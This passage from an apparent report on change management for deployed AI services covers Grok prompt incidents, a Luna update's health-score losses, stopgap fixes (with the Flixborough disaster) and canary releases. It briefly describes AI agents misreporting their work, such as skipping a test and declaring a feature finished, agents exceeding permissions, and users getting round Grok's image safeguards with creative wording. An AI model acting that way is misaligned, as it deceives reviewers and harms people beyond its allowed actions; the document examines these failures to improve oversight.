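| HealthBench | 50.4 | 48.2 | −2.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 | −4.4 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 | −1.7 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 | −0.8 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.7 | 48.7 | −3.0 |

The main HealthBench score is adjusted for length, so its drop is probably not only due to the test scoring long answers higher. The Consensus score, which covers behaviour that doctors agreed was important, fell by 1.7 points. This increased its distance from a perfect score by about a third, from 5.0 to 6.7 points.

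An approver could defend this trade because flattery can do serious harm, the new version still made fewer factual errors than the August model, and OpenAI kept the same safeguards. OpenAI also told users about the change. It had not announced the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, but it later promised to announce even subtle updates. Its notes on a small style update in May 2026 suggest that it has done so at least sometimes.

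The comparison with August is less reassuring than it looks because free users had already had the better version for three weeks, so the update was a step back for them. It went to people on the free and cheapest plans and people using ChatGPT without an account. Other subscribers get the new version only as a fallback when they reach a limit. Shorter answers also cost less to produce, which matters most on a service that earns little per user. OpenAI has not said that cost was a factor, and reducing flattery is enough reason for the change.

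The published evidence covers the update's drawbacks better than its benefits. The technology site Mixed pointed out that OpenAI gave no example conversations or comparative results for the reduction in flattery. OpenAI showed the factual error rates only in a chart. Readers can see that the health scores fell, but not whether flattery fell enough to justify it. The people who approved the update may have had the figures on flattery.

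People who approve a change need accurate evaluation results. On 22 September, when GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, OpenAI corrected the HealthBench results in the model's safety document because it had run the evaluation with a wrong setting. When a decision depends on one or two scores, it is worth having a second person set up and run those tests again.

OpenAI may have treated the two models of autumn 2026 differently because they cause different kinds of harm. An agent that exceeds its permissions can delete a customer's files in one visible incident. Luna's extra errors are spread over many conversations, and each looks like an ordinary mistake. But if 10 million people a day asked a health question and the update made one more answer in 1,000 bad, that would be 10,000 more bad answers a day.

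Legal pressure may have mattered here too, this time in favour of release. On 14 October Arizona's attorney general sued OpenAI, accusing it of concealing features that make ChatGPT excessively flattering to keep people, including minors, using it. The Luna update came 15 days later. But OpenAI had been working on the flattery problem since 2025, so the timing may be a coincidence.

Outsiders can't tell how much each of these reasons counted. OpenAI has not disclosed what limits its approvers used for either model, whether they set them before seeing the results, or who signed the decisions. It also hasn't published GPT-6.1 Astra's test scores, so outsiders can't compare that model's loss of honesty with GPT-6.2's. One cancellation shows that OpenAI can block a flagship model for its behaviour, but outsiders don't know how many other candidates it has stopped, because an update stopped without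 an announcement may never get a public name.

### Grok: changes that bypassed review

Grok replies to users who mention it in posts on the social network X, so its mistakes are immediately public. In February 2025, users found a line in Grok 3's system prompt instructing the model to ignore sources that claim Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreads misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said on X that an employee had added the line without asking anyone for confirmation, thinking it would help. He also said that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, and that Musk was not involved. xAI removed the line when users pointed it out.

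Babuschkin meant this as a defence, but it shows that no control stopped one well-meaning person from changing how a public chatbot treated criticism of the company's owner. A company can't rely on culture to prevent such changes, especially by new employees.

A more serious incident followed at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, when someone changed the prompt of the version of Grok that replies on X. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated posts, including one about a baseball player's salary. In a statement the next day, xAI called the change an "unauthorized modification" that had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made the change had circumvented the company's review process for prompts.

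xAI did not name the person or explain how they had got round the process. Musk, who was born in South Africa, had himself promoted similar claims, and some commentators wondered whether the instruction reflected the owner's views. No public evidence shows that Musk ordered it. The February incident raises a more practical doubt, about what there was to circumvent. Perhaps xAI had introduced a compulsory review since then, and someone with unusual privileges bypassed it. Or perhaps the review was a custom that any engineer with access could ignore. A company would need to fix different things in each case.

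xAI promised three measures. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code, so that the public could check every change. It would add controls to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. And it would set up a team to watch Grok's answers round the clock and respond to incidents that automatic systems had missed.

Less than two months later, on 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised on 12 July and explained that an update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July had altered code that runs before the model receives a request. The update accidentally restored old instructions that encouraged Grok to offend politically correct people and to match the tone of the post it was answering, so Grok echoed extremist posts. The faulty code was live for 16 hours. Engineers identified the harmful lines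 by ablation, the method Anthropic later used on Claude Code.

This explanation is plausible for much of what happened, but probably not all of it. The published prompts showed that around 6 July xAI had added an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided that Grok could substantiate them. The company deleted the instruction on 8 July. Journalists had also reported remarks by Grok about Jewish executives in Hollywood on 6 July, before the faulty update went live. The historian Angus Johnston pointed out that in one widely shared exchange Grok had introduced the antisemitism itself, because there was no earlier bigoted post for it to echo.

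xAI kept the promise to publish its prompts, and without it outsiders could not have found the July instruction so easily. But by the company's own account, other code had added the old instructions, so someone reading the published prompt would probably not have seen them. The published file is informative only if it matches the full text that the model receives.

It is less clear whether xAI kept its promise of compulsory review. The company did not say whether anyone had reviewed the July update. If someone did, they missed its effect. If the new controls covered only the prompt file, they did not apply to the update, even though it changed the model's instructions just as an edit to that file would have. Similarly, the hash check described earlier would have caught the July fault only if xAI had applied it to the complete instructions, after every program had added its part.

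xAI was slow to respond despite its round-the-clock monitoring. It reported noticing bad answers on the morning of 8 July but didn't switch off Grok's public text replies until that afternoon, and many of the worst posts came in between. A monitoring team needs permission to stop the system without first finding someone else to approve it.

### Reviewing changes that AI has written

All these procedures depend on a person having time to read the change. Coding agents now write a large part of the code at AI companies. A company can get more code from them by paying for more computing, but that doesn't give its reviewers more hours to read it.

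Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (September 2026) reported that the use of coding agents inside OpenAI had grown exponentially that year. At the prices customers pay, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of tokens a day, and researchers at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000 worth. These figures indicate how heavily researchers use agents, but they don't measure how many changes reviewers have to read, because they include the text agents read as well as what they write, and many experiments never reach a live product.

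A simple model from queueing theory shows how quickly a backlog could form. If changes arrive at random at an average of $\lambda$ a day, and a reviewer can handle an average of $\mu$ a day, the average time from submission to verdict is

$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

in working days, assuming that review times also vary at random. A reviewer who can handle ten changes a day and receives eight returns each one after half a day on average. If agents raise the number to 9.5, the average becomes two days. An increase of 19 percent in the work has made the delay four times as long, and from ten changes a day onwards the queue grows without limit. The obvious way to shorten it is to read each change less carefully, which no record of approvals would show.

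AI can do part of the reading. On 29 September, OpenAI added a feature to Codex that summarises a proposed change, lists possible problems and explains sections of the code on request. A related service checks new code for security flaws and drafts fixes for a person to review. In a later test, Anthropic's automated reviewer found the Claude Code caching bug described earlier.

A reviewer who reads only an AI agent's summary depends on the agent to be honest about its own work. Dishonesty of this kind was one of the two faults that kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market. Suppose an agent can't find a test file, skips that test and reports that the feature is finished. The reviewer will approve it. To catch this, the reviewer needs the change itself and a test log that a separate program writes and the agent can't edit.

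An AI reviewer may also share the writer's blind spots. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20 percent of the faults the writer lets through. If their misses are independent, both miss only 4 percent of those faults. If they are copies of the same model and miss the same faults, the second catches nothing new and the figure stays at 20 percent. Two similar models probably fall somewhere in between, so a company gains more from adding a person or a reviewer built on a different model than from adding a second copy.

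Under separation of duties, the person who sets an agent to work should count as the author of what it writes. Otherwise one engineer could have one agent write a change and another agent approve it, with no second person involved. Agents should not hold credentials for approving or releasing anything, because a model that pushes ahead without permission might use them.

Companies can't have people read every change closely, so they have to choose which ones most need human review. A person should review any change to system prompts, safety filters or the code that assembles a model's instructions, even if it is only one line long. A person should also review changes to access rules, because anyone who can quietly change those can remove all the other controls.

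## Temporary and emergency fixes

A temporary fix, or stopgap, limits a fault until someone removes its cause. When a live model starts giving bad answers, the quickest stopgap is often to edit its system prompt or a safety filter. Stopgaps tend to go unreviewed because they are urgent, look small and are meant to last only days. The person who should review them may also be unavailable.

These fixes can still be unsafe, because the urgency of a fault is no evidence that the fix is good. A short edit can have large effects, as the 100-word limit in Claude Code did. Temporary fixes also tend to stay in place after they are no longer needed. The US workplace-safety regulator, OSHA, tells chemical plants in its *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)* that temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes and may become permanent if nobody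 controls them.

### The Flixborough bypass

The Nypro works at Flixborough made caprolactam, a raw material for nylon. Cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, flowed through a row of six reactors at about 155°C and more than eight times atmospheric pressure. On 27 March 1974, staff found that reactor 5 was leaking through a crack, which turned out to be 1.8 metres long.

An earlier stopgap had caused the crack. Mundy's *Flixborough 50 Years On* recounts the official inquiry's finding that workers had dealt with a small leak by spraying cooling water on the outside of the reactor. Nitrates from an additive in the water made the steel crack. Mundy thinks a review might not have foreseen this, since it would have needed both a chemist who knew the water and an engineer who knew about corrosion.

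The managers met the next day and decided to remove reactor 5 and connect reactor 4 to reactor 6 with a pipe, so that production could continue. Turney writes in *Flixborough* that the inquiry found nobody at the meeting seemed to regard this as more than "a routine plumbing job". The works engineer, a qualified mechanical engineer, had left some time before. The company had arranged to get such expertise from one of its owners but didn't ask for any.

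The job was not routine. Reactor 6 stood lower than reactor 4, so the pipe had to bend. It hung between two bellows, flexible metal joints that can take up movement along their length but not sideways forces. The openings were 70 cm across, an area of about 3,850 cm², so the force pushing on each end at working pressure was roughly

$$F = pA \approx 8.8 \text{ kg/cm}^2 \times 3{,}850 \text{ cm}^2 \approx 34 \text{ tonnes}$$

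The inquiry's own figure was about 38 tonnes. The pipe rested on scaffolding, and because it was bent, the forces at its two ends did not line up and tended to twist it. Nobody calculated whether the pipe or the bellows could withstand these forces, according to *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, a summary by HSE, Britain's workplace-safety regulator. The only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. Workers checked the finished assembly for leaks at about normal working pressure, but did not test its strength at a higher pressure.

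The bypass held for two months, which may have made it look sound. At the end of May the operators shut the plant down to repair leaks elsewhere, and on 1 June they began to restart it. They were short of nitrogen, which they needed to control the pressure, and had departed from the written start-up procedure. At about 16:53 a cloud of cyclohexane escaped and exploded. The explosion killed 28 people, 18 of them in the control room, and would have killed many more on a weekday.

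Engineers still disagree about what failed first. The inquiry blamed the bypass. Experts hired by Nypro and its insurers argued that a nearby 8-inch pipe had failed after a fire, and that the resulting explosion broke the bypass. The inquiry rejected this because it required too many unlikely events in a row. But replicas of the bypass did not leak until the pressure was well above the level at which the plant's safety valve would have opened, which weakened the inquiry's own account. The explosion had destroyed the control room's records and killed the operators. HSE still says a fire on the 8-inch pipe may have caused the rupture.

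The dispute affects how much a review could have achieved. Turney believes modern procedures, together with proper design standards, would almost certainly have prevented the disaster. If the 8-inch pipe failed first, a stronger bypass might only have made the disaster smaller. Under either account, the managers restarted the plant without knowing why reactor 5 had cracked and without inspecting the other five. The inquiry thought a crack of that size could itself have led to a release as bad as the actual one.

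The inquiry recommended that companies design, build and test every modification to the same standard as the original plant. ICI, then a large British chemical company, began reviewing its own modifications before the inquiry reported. It found that it controlled expensive projects well but cheap ones much less well, although the cheap ones had caused near misses and small accidents. It then required a written safety assessment for every modification, with a checklist for minor changes and a full hazard study for major ones. Other British companies with high-risk plants adopted the same approach.

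### What the US rule requires, and how far it fits software

Since 1992, OSHA's management-of-change rule, 29 CFR 1910.119(l), has required employers at US plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals to have written procedures for every change except a "replacement in kind", such as swapping a worn valve for an identical one. Before any change, employers must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new operating instructions, how long the change needs to last, and who must authorise it. They must also train the affected workers before restarting the changed part of the plant.

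The rule sets no maximum duration for a temporary change. In its guidance, OSHA advises employers to set a time limit, monitor it, and make sure the equipment returns to its original condition at the end. A checklist reviewed by an authorised person may be enough for a minor change that everyone understands.

The rule's five questions fit a prompt patch well, although the rule doesn't apply to chatbots. The Flixborough bypass also passed a test under ordinary conditions, worked for weeks, and broke when conditions changed, a pattern familiar to software engineers. The closest software equivalent to a replacement in kind is restoring an earlier version exactly, and even that needs some care because the software around the model may have changed since.

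In other respects AI developers have an easier task. They can run a changed model on a test server, where its failure hurts nobody, release a patch to a few users first, and undo most edits in minutes. But one edit can reach hundreds of millions of people at once, and nobody can calculate the effect of a new sentence in a prompt the way an engineer can calculate the force on the pipe.

The purpose of the fix matters too. Closing the Flixborough plant had already removed the danger, and the managers installed the bypass to resume production. A patch to a model that is harming people may reduce the harm. Only a fix that reduces harm has a good claim to a faster review, because delaying one meant to resume production mainly costs money.

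### OpenAI's patch and rollback of GPT-4o

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, having given too much weight to a favourable A/B test. It watched early use and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

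The patch came first because new wording can take effect in the next conversation, while a rollback means moving a large amount of traffic to different weights. Servers have to load the old model first, and switching too many at once could cause an outage. OpenAI says it took its time with the rollback to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

Without the patch, users would have had the unmodified flattering model for at least another day. But the patch only gave the model new instructions, which could counteract its trained tendency to flatter but not remove it from the weights. OpenAI said it made the edit to reduce much of the harm quickly, but it has not published figures on how well this worked. Its account also doesn't mention any tests of the new instructions.

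Combining a prompt patch with a rollback creates a further risk, because instructions strong enough to restrain a flattering model might make a balanced one cold or argumentative. OpenAI therefore had to decide when to remove the added instructions as the old version replaced the new one. OpenAI didn't say in its account when, or whether, it did so. The safest method is to tie the patch to the faulty version, so that traffic moving to the old weights also gets the old prompt.

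OpenAI used its stopgap for about as long as it needed one, and the rollback removed the cause of the fault from the live service. Anthropic had problems when it removed a stopgap it had kept for about eight months.

### The Claude workaround and the fault behind it

Setting a model's temperature to zero removes the randomness from its choice of words, so the serving software should always pick the most probable next token. In December 2024, Anthropic found that Claude sometimes dropped that token when running on TPUs, Google's AI chips. Its engineers added a workaround for the temperature-zero case before they knew the cause.

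Anthropic later traced the problem to a mismatch in numerical precision. Claude computed its probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip, could run some steps in a 32-bit format for speed. The difference matters when two tokens have nearly equal probabilities, such as 0.4000 and 0.4005. The 16-bit format rounds both to about 0.4004, while the 32-bit format keeps the second one higher. Different steps could therefore rank different tokens first, and the top token sometimes dropped out.

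The compiler was working as designed, with a setting that allowed the extra precision on by default. In August 2025 Anthropic rewrote its sampling code, the part that picks the tokens, so that the steps would agree. The engineers believed this had removed the cause, so they took out the December workaround. They released the new code on 25 or 26 August (the company's report gives both dates).

Removing the workaround exposed a different fault, which it had been hiding by accident. To save time, Anthropic's software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. The method was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely candidates, where they hardly matter. A compiler bug sometimes made it return completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together).

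The fault was hard to reproduce. It appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether the engineers had debugging tools on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Two other infrastructure faults were affecting Claude during the same weeks, which made users' complaints harder to interpret.

Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change for that model on 4 September. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing user reports that fitted the bug. It never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled that model back as a precaution. The rollbacks presumably restored the old workaround, so this temporary fix was briefly the safest code available again.

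For the permanent fix, Anthropic switched to an exact method of finding the top tokens and ran some further steps at 32-bit precision. It had avoided the exact method because it used to be much too slow, but the engineers found during the investigation that this was no longer true. They accepted a small loss of efficiency. Anthropic also worked with the compiler's developers to fix the underlying bug.

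The engineers found a real cause, fixed it and removed code that seemed to have no further use, as a careful team should. But they wrongly assumed that the workaround did only what it was meant to do. The rest of the system had been running with it for eight months, so removing it was a new change that needed its own test.

### The restrictions on Grok's image editing

Shortly before Christmas 2025, X added a button that let users alter any picture on the platform with Grok, according to Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*. Complaints of abuse soon followed, as people used the chatbot to undress women and children in real photographs. Requests surged after 31 December, when Elon Musk posted a Grok-generated image of himself in a bikini.

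Grok's public account posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) estimated that at least 1.8 million of them sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns against online abuse, checked a random sample of 20,000 images and found 101 sexualised images of children, which implies more than 23,000 in total.

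The first public response was a post from Grok's own account. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted the post on 3 January as saying that "lapses in safeguards" had been identified and that urgent fixes were under way. A chatbot writes most of that account's posts, so this is weak evidence of what the engineers were doing.

X imposed the first clear restriction on 8 and 9 January, when it limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. The number of images fell sharply. Paying users could still make the same pictures, though supporters of the restriction could argue that these users are easier to identify, as Fortune (2026) noted. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the separate Grok app remained free. The paywall therefore reduced the number of people who could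 misuse Grok's account on X, but it did not make the image editor any safer.

In mid-January, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The company said this applied to everyone, including subscribers (Channels TV, 2026). X also promised to block such images on X wherever they were illegal (Matthews, 2026), but did not mention the standalone Grok website.

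This block worked fairly well on Grok's public account. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis, though it still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. But people could still make such edits in other ways. TechSpot reported that staff at The Verge did so with free accounts in the UK, one of the places where the block was supposed to apply. A researcher at the non-profit AI Forensics could still generate nudity on Grok's own website.

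Nine Reuters reporters tested Grok with clothed photographs of themselves and each other, telling it that the people shown had not consented. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. The rate fell from 82 to 67 percent, but a difference this large would appear by chance about one time in ten, and the two batches may not have been equally difficult. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused every identical or near-identical request Reuters tried, so a much tighter block was technically possible.

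Reporters kept finding gaps in the safeguards. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) found that they stopped obvious requests but creative wording could get round them. In April an NBC News review again found such images of real people on X, according to NewsX. X responded that it prohibited users from undressing real people with its tools. In June WIRED found sexualised deepfakes of famous women on Grok's website, and the companies removed them only after WIRED asked, according to International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

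The January measures ended the flood of images on Grok's public account, where victims had seen themselves undressed in front of strangers. But each measure restricted only particular users, places, routes to the image editor or kinds of clothing, and the editor itself could still produce the pictures. If xAI had listed every route to the editor and tested each with the same 20 prompts, it would probably have found most of the gaps before journalists did. It could also have switched off all editing of photographs of people until it had a block that worked on every route. The edit button was only about two weeks old, so few users would have depended on it.

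British law already calls for a review before a change like this button. On 12 January, Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, began investigating X for possible breaches that include failing to update its risk assessment before making significant changes to the service, according to *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026). Fines can reach 10 percent of worldwide revenue. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the case as open on 14 October. In the EU, none of X's three published annual risk reports mentioned Grok, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).

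### Rules for an emergency fix

Some chemical plants have a fast route for urgent changes, which Mundy describes as a shortened procedure followed by a fuller assessment at the first opportunity. This works only if someone competent to judge the change is on duty whenever the plant is running. Similarly, an AI company that may need to patch a prompt outside working hours needs a reviewer on call as well as an engineer.

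The shortened review can fit on one page. Besides the usual description of the change, the engineer writes down the fault it is meant to limit and how long the fix should stay. A second person reads the page and the change, and the team runs a small test. For a patch against flattery, the test might use 50 prompts that invite flattery and 70 on other subjects, including medical questions and users in distress. Running all 120 prompts on both versions produces 240 answers and takes about 40 minutes at the speed of Xu and Wu's tests.

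A test this small can catch only large failures. If none of the 50 flattery prompts produces a bad answer, the true failure rate on similar prompts could still be almost 6 percent. That is acceptable for a few days, because the short review only has to show that the patch helps and does no obvious new damage. The full set of tests should follow within about a week and compare the patched system with the last fully reviewed version.

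Every stopgap needs a named owner who stays responsible for it after the emergency is over. If the owner changes jobs, a new owner has to be named. Otherwise, the only person who knows why the fix is in the code may have left.

A temporary patch also needs an expiry date. It is safer for that date to trigger an alarm than to have software delete the patch automatically, because deletion might expose the original fault or a hidden one when nobody is watching. The owner then has to remove the patch, put it through full review as a permanent change, or ask someone more senior for a single extension. Mundy recommends that managers track how many temporary changes are in place and how many are past their expiry date.

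Before removing a stopgap, the team should run the system with and without it under realistic conditions and compare the results. For Claude's sampling code, a program could have checked whether the approximate method found the same top token as the exact one. If a fault affects a share $f$ of requests, the number of independent requests needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once is

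$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)} \approx \frac{3}{f}$$

Detecting a fault that affects one request in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 requests. Because the Claude bug appeared only at certain batch sizes, the team would have had to send that many at each size it used, with the debugging tools off. Comparing two tokens takes a computer almost no time, though, and nobody has to grade the answers.

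### When waiting does more harm

A review can also prolong the harm that a fix is meant to stop. Suppose a fault causes $h$ bad answers an hour and a patch would prevent a share $e$ of them. Reviewing the patch for $d$ hours then costs $d \times h \times e$ bad answers. The review pays for itself only if it prevents more than that:

$$d \times h \times e < p \times c \times L$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the patch contains a serious new fault, $c$ the chance that the review catches it, and $L$ the number of bad answers the new fault would cause if missed. Suppose the original fault causes 10,000 bad answers an hour and the patch would stop 60 percent of them. The patch has a 5 percent chance of containing a new fault that would cause 500,000 bad answers before anyone noticed. A one-hour review with a 50 percent chance of catching the new fault would let through 6,000 bad answers that the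 patch would have stopped, but would prevent 12,500 on average. An eight-hour review would let through 48,000, and even a perfect one would prevent only 25,000 on average.

The numbers are invented, and an engineer won't know the real ones during an incident. But the example shows why a short review is usually worthwhile, even when a long one would do more harm than good. In January 2026, Grok was posting about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, by the lower of the two estimates. At that rate, delaying the paywall by a day to design a better block would have been a mistake.

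Switching a feature off generally needs less review than adding new instructions, because the team already knows how the product works without that feature. Reviewers mainly need to check whether anyone depends on the feature for something important. If switching it off stops the harm, the developer has time to review the permanent fix properly instead of rushing out a series of patches.

Mundy points out that a slow procedure also leads people to work around it. A fast route gives them less reason to, but teams with a deadline are then tempted to call ordinary changes emergencies. A company can limit this by reserving the route for fixes that reduce a harm already under way, and by having someone outside the product team check afterwards whether each emergency was real. The Flixborough bypass would not have qualified for the fast route, so it would have had to wait for its drawings and calculations.

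## Staged release, monitoring and rollback

Some faults appear only in live use, however carefully a company tests a change. A staged release limits the damage only if the team can restore the old version and notices the fault while few people have the change.

### From staff to everyone

The company's own employees usually get a change first. Engineers may also copy live requests to the changed system and discard its answers, which tests it on real questions without affecting customers. They call this shadow traffic. Next comes the canary group, then larger shares of users. For the invented prompt line that limits answers to three sentences, the plan might look like this:

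| Stage | Who gets the change | What the team measures | What halts the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, 2 days | Employees using the public version | Failed tasks, strange answers | A serious fault that a second person can reproduce |
| Canary, 3 days | 1% of conversations, at random | Failed requests, waiting times, filter blocks, repeated questions | A clear rise over the old version, or one confirmed case of dangerous advice |
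| Wider release, 4 days | 10%, then 50% | The same, separately for each platform, language and subject | A clear rise in any of these groups |
| Everyone | All users | The same, plus complaints and regular evaluations of the live system | The same, followed by a rollback |

The team should compare the canary group with people using the old version at the same time. Comparing it with last week's figures can mislead, because students ask different questions during exams than in the holidays. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that canary methods come from ordinary software, and that researchers have hardly studied how well they work for models when the incoming data keeps shifting.

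Who is in the early group also matters. OpenAI often releases by subscription plan. On 7 October 2026 it began giving GPT-6 to paying customers, and free users were to follow from the next day. Because the paid plans used GPT-6 Sol and the free plans used GPT-6 Luna, the extra day could expose faults in the new interface but very few in Luna. OpenAI may also run random canaries without mentioning them in its release notes.

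A lightly loaded canary server can behave slightly differently from a busy one. Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, gave a small open model 500 questions, first one at a time and then in batches of 50. The most probable next token changed for 1 percent of the questions. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) recommends replaying recorded requests at increasing load before release. This mainly tests how much traffic the system can handle, but the team could also compare the answers.

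### When to halt

Automatic monitoring works best for crashes. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, studied 156 serious incidents at Microsoft from April to June 2025. Monitors detected about 74 percent of the incidents, and about the same share produced a standard server error that any program can count.

Bad answers are harder to detect. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, examined Microsoft incidents up to February 2024. People had to report 38.3 percent of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7 percent in other cloud services. Part of the gap may be because almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview. But users were often the ones who found poor or inappropriate output.

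Alarm thresholds are difficult to set for a small group. One monitor that Chen and colleagues describe raises an alarm when more than 4 percent of calls fail within an hour. In a canary group with 50 requests an hour, three failures would trigger it. If 1 percent of requests normally fail, chance alone will trigger the alarm in about 1.4 percent of hours, or at least once on about 28 percent of days. On a busy service, a fault that tripled the failure rate from 1 to 3 percent would probably never trigger it. Comparing the new version's failure rate with the old version's avoids missing such a fault.

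Frequent checks raise the risk of a false alarm even when the new version is compared with the old one, because each check is another chance for a random difference to seem real. Netflix uses sequential tests, which keep the overall false-alarm rate fixed however often the software checks. According to *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022), this lets a program monitor a canary continuously and stop it automatically. For a chat model, the same method could track format errors, refusals or a grader's scores.

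Some bad results don't require a rollback. Wu and Xu propose three levels of response for changes to serving software. Engineers log minor problems. For more serious ones, they freeze the release or send the affected requests to a safer configuration. For the worst, they return to the reference version. These levels would also suit changes to prompts and filters.

The halting rule also has to allow for losses that the approver has already accepted. OpenAI knew on the day of the October 2026 Luna update that the new version made more factual errors, so a rule against any increase in errors would have stopped the release immediately. The team should write down the accepted loss and halt if live results are clearly worse than the recorded level.

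### How many conversations it takes to find a rare harm

Suppose a change makes a chatbot give dangerous advice in one conversation out of 10,000. By the formula used earlier for testing a stopgap, the canary needs about 30,000 conversations for a 95 percent chance that the fault occurs at least once. But somebody also has to notice it. If a fault affects a share $f$ of conversations and users report a share $r$ of the cases, the number needed for one report is

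$$n \approx \frac{3}{f \times r}$$

If users report one case in 100, the team needs about 3 million conversations for the same chance of a single report.

A very large service can reach these numbers quickly. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* says a billion people use ChatGPT each week. If each had only one conversation a week, a 1 percent canary would cover 30,000 conversations in about half an hour and 3 million in just over two days. At the same percentage, a company with 100,000 conversations a day would need 30 days to reach 30,000 and more than eight years to reach 3 million.

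Customers who build on a model usually have much less traffic. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends testing a prompt change on 5 to 10 percent of traffic for 24 to 48 hours. For the company with 100,000 conversations a day, 5 percent over two days is 10,000 conversations. The fault would have a 63 percent chance of occurring in that sample, but only about a 1 percent chance of being reported. The test is long enough to catch common failures, such as answers in the wrong format, but a lack of reports from a canary of this size is almost no evidence that rare harms are absent.

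One report may not be enough to reveal a fault. If users already send a similar report once in a million conversations for other reasons, a fault that adds one more per million only doubles the rate. The team would then need about 9 million conversations for an 80 percent chance of noticing the increase, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm.

Raising $r$ is usually more practical than waiting. An automatic check that detects half of the dangerous answers reduces the number needed for one detection from 3 million to 60,000. The check only detects kinds of harm that someone has described in advance, so the developer still needs to give users an easy way to report other kinds.

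### Two Claude faults of August 2025

On 5 August 2025, Anthropic began misrouting some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a coming version that could process a million tokens at once. Those servers gave worse answers to ordinary requests. At first the error affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and unintentionally sent many more short requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests.

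The routing was also "sticky": follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so an unlucky user could get poor answers for a whole conversation while most people noticed nothing. About 30 percent of active Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. On Amazon's cloud service the error never affected more than 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's it affected fewer than one in 250,000.

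A second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured some of its Google TPU servers. A speed optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong in the answer. A reply to a question in English might contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. The compiler fault described in the previous section began at about the same time.

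Anthropic was already using benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and canary groups. Its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. For example, a stray Thai word in the middle of a calculation may not change the final result.

Averages also hid the routing error. Suppose misrouted requests failed 10 percentage points more often than others. With 0.8 percent of requests affected, the average success rate would fall by 0.08 points, far too little for an ordinary evaluation to detect. Even with 16 percent affected, it would fall by only 1.6 points. A benchmark run on correctly configured servers would have missed the error.

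Anthropic does not explain exactly why its canary groups missed the faults. For the routing error, the original canary may have contained too few bad answers. The later jump came from a separate load-balancing change. Engineers testing such a change normally check speed and failed requests, so they would have had little reason to compare answers.

Users did notice the faults, but these had different symptoms and affected different models and platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the engineers didn't immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change.

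Privacy controls slowed the diagnosis further. Anthropic limits when its engineers may read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so engineers couldn't freely open a sample of bad answers and look for a pattern. Removing these limits would speed up debugging but seriously harm privacy, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses and their employers' secrets. It is also unnecessary for some faults. For example, a program can count Thai characters in replies to English questions without showing anyone the conversation.

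Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters to its release process and developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the live system. This measure addresses the routing error most directly, because the test requests take the same route as customers' requests. Anthropic also planned tools for investigating user feedback without weakening privacy.

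These measures did not prevent the Claude Code faults that Anthropic reported in spring 2026, but those faults were in the product around the model, where evaluations of the servers would not have exposed them.

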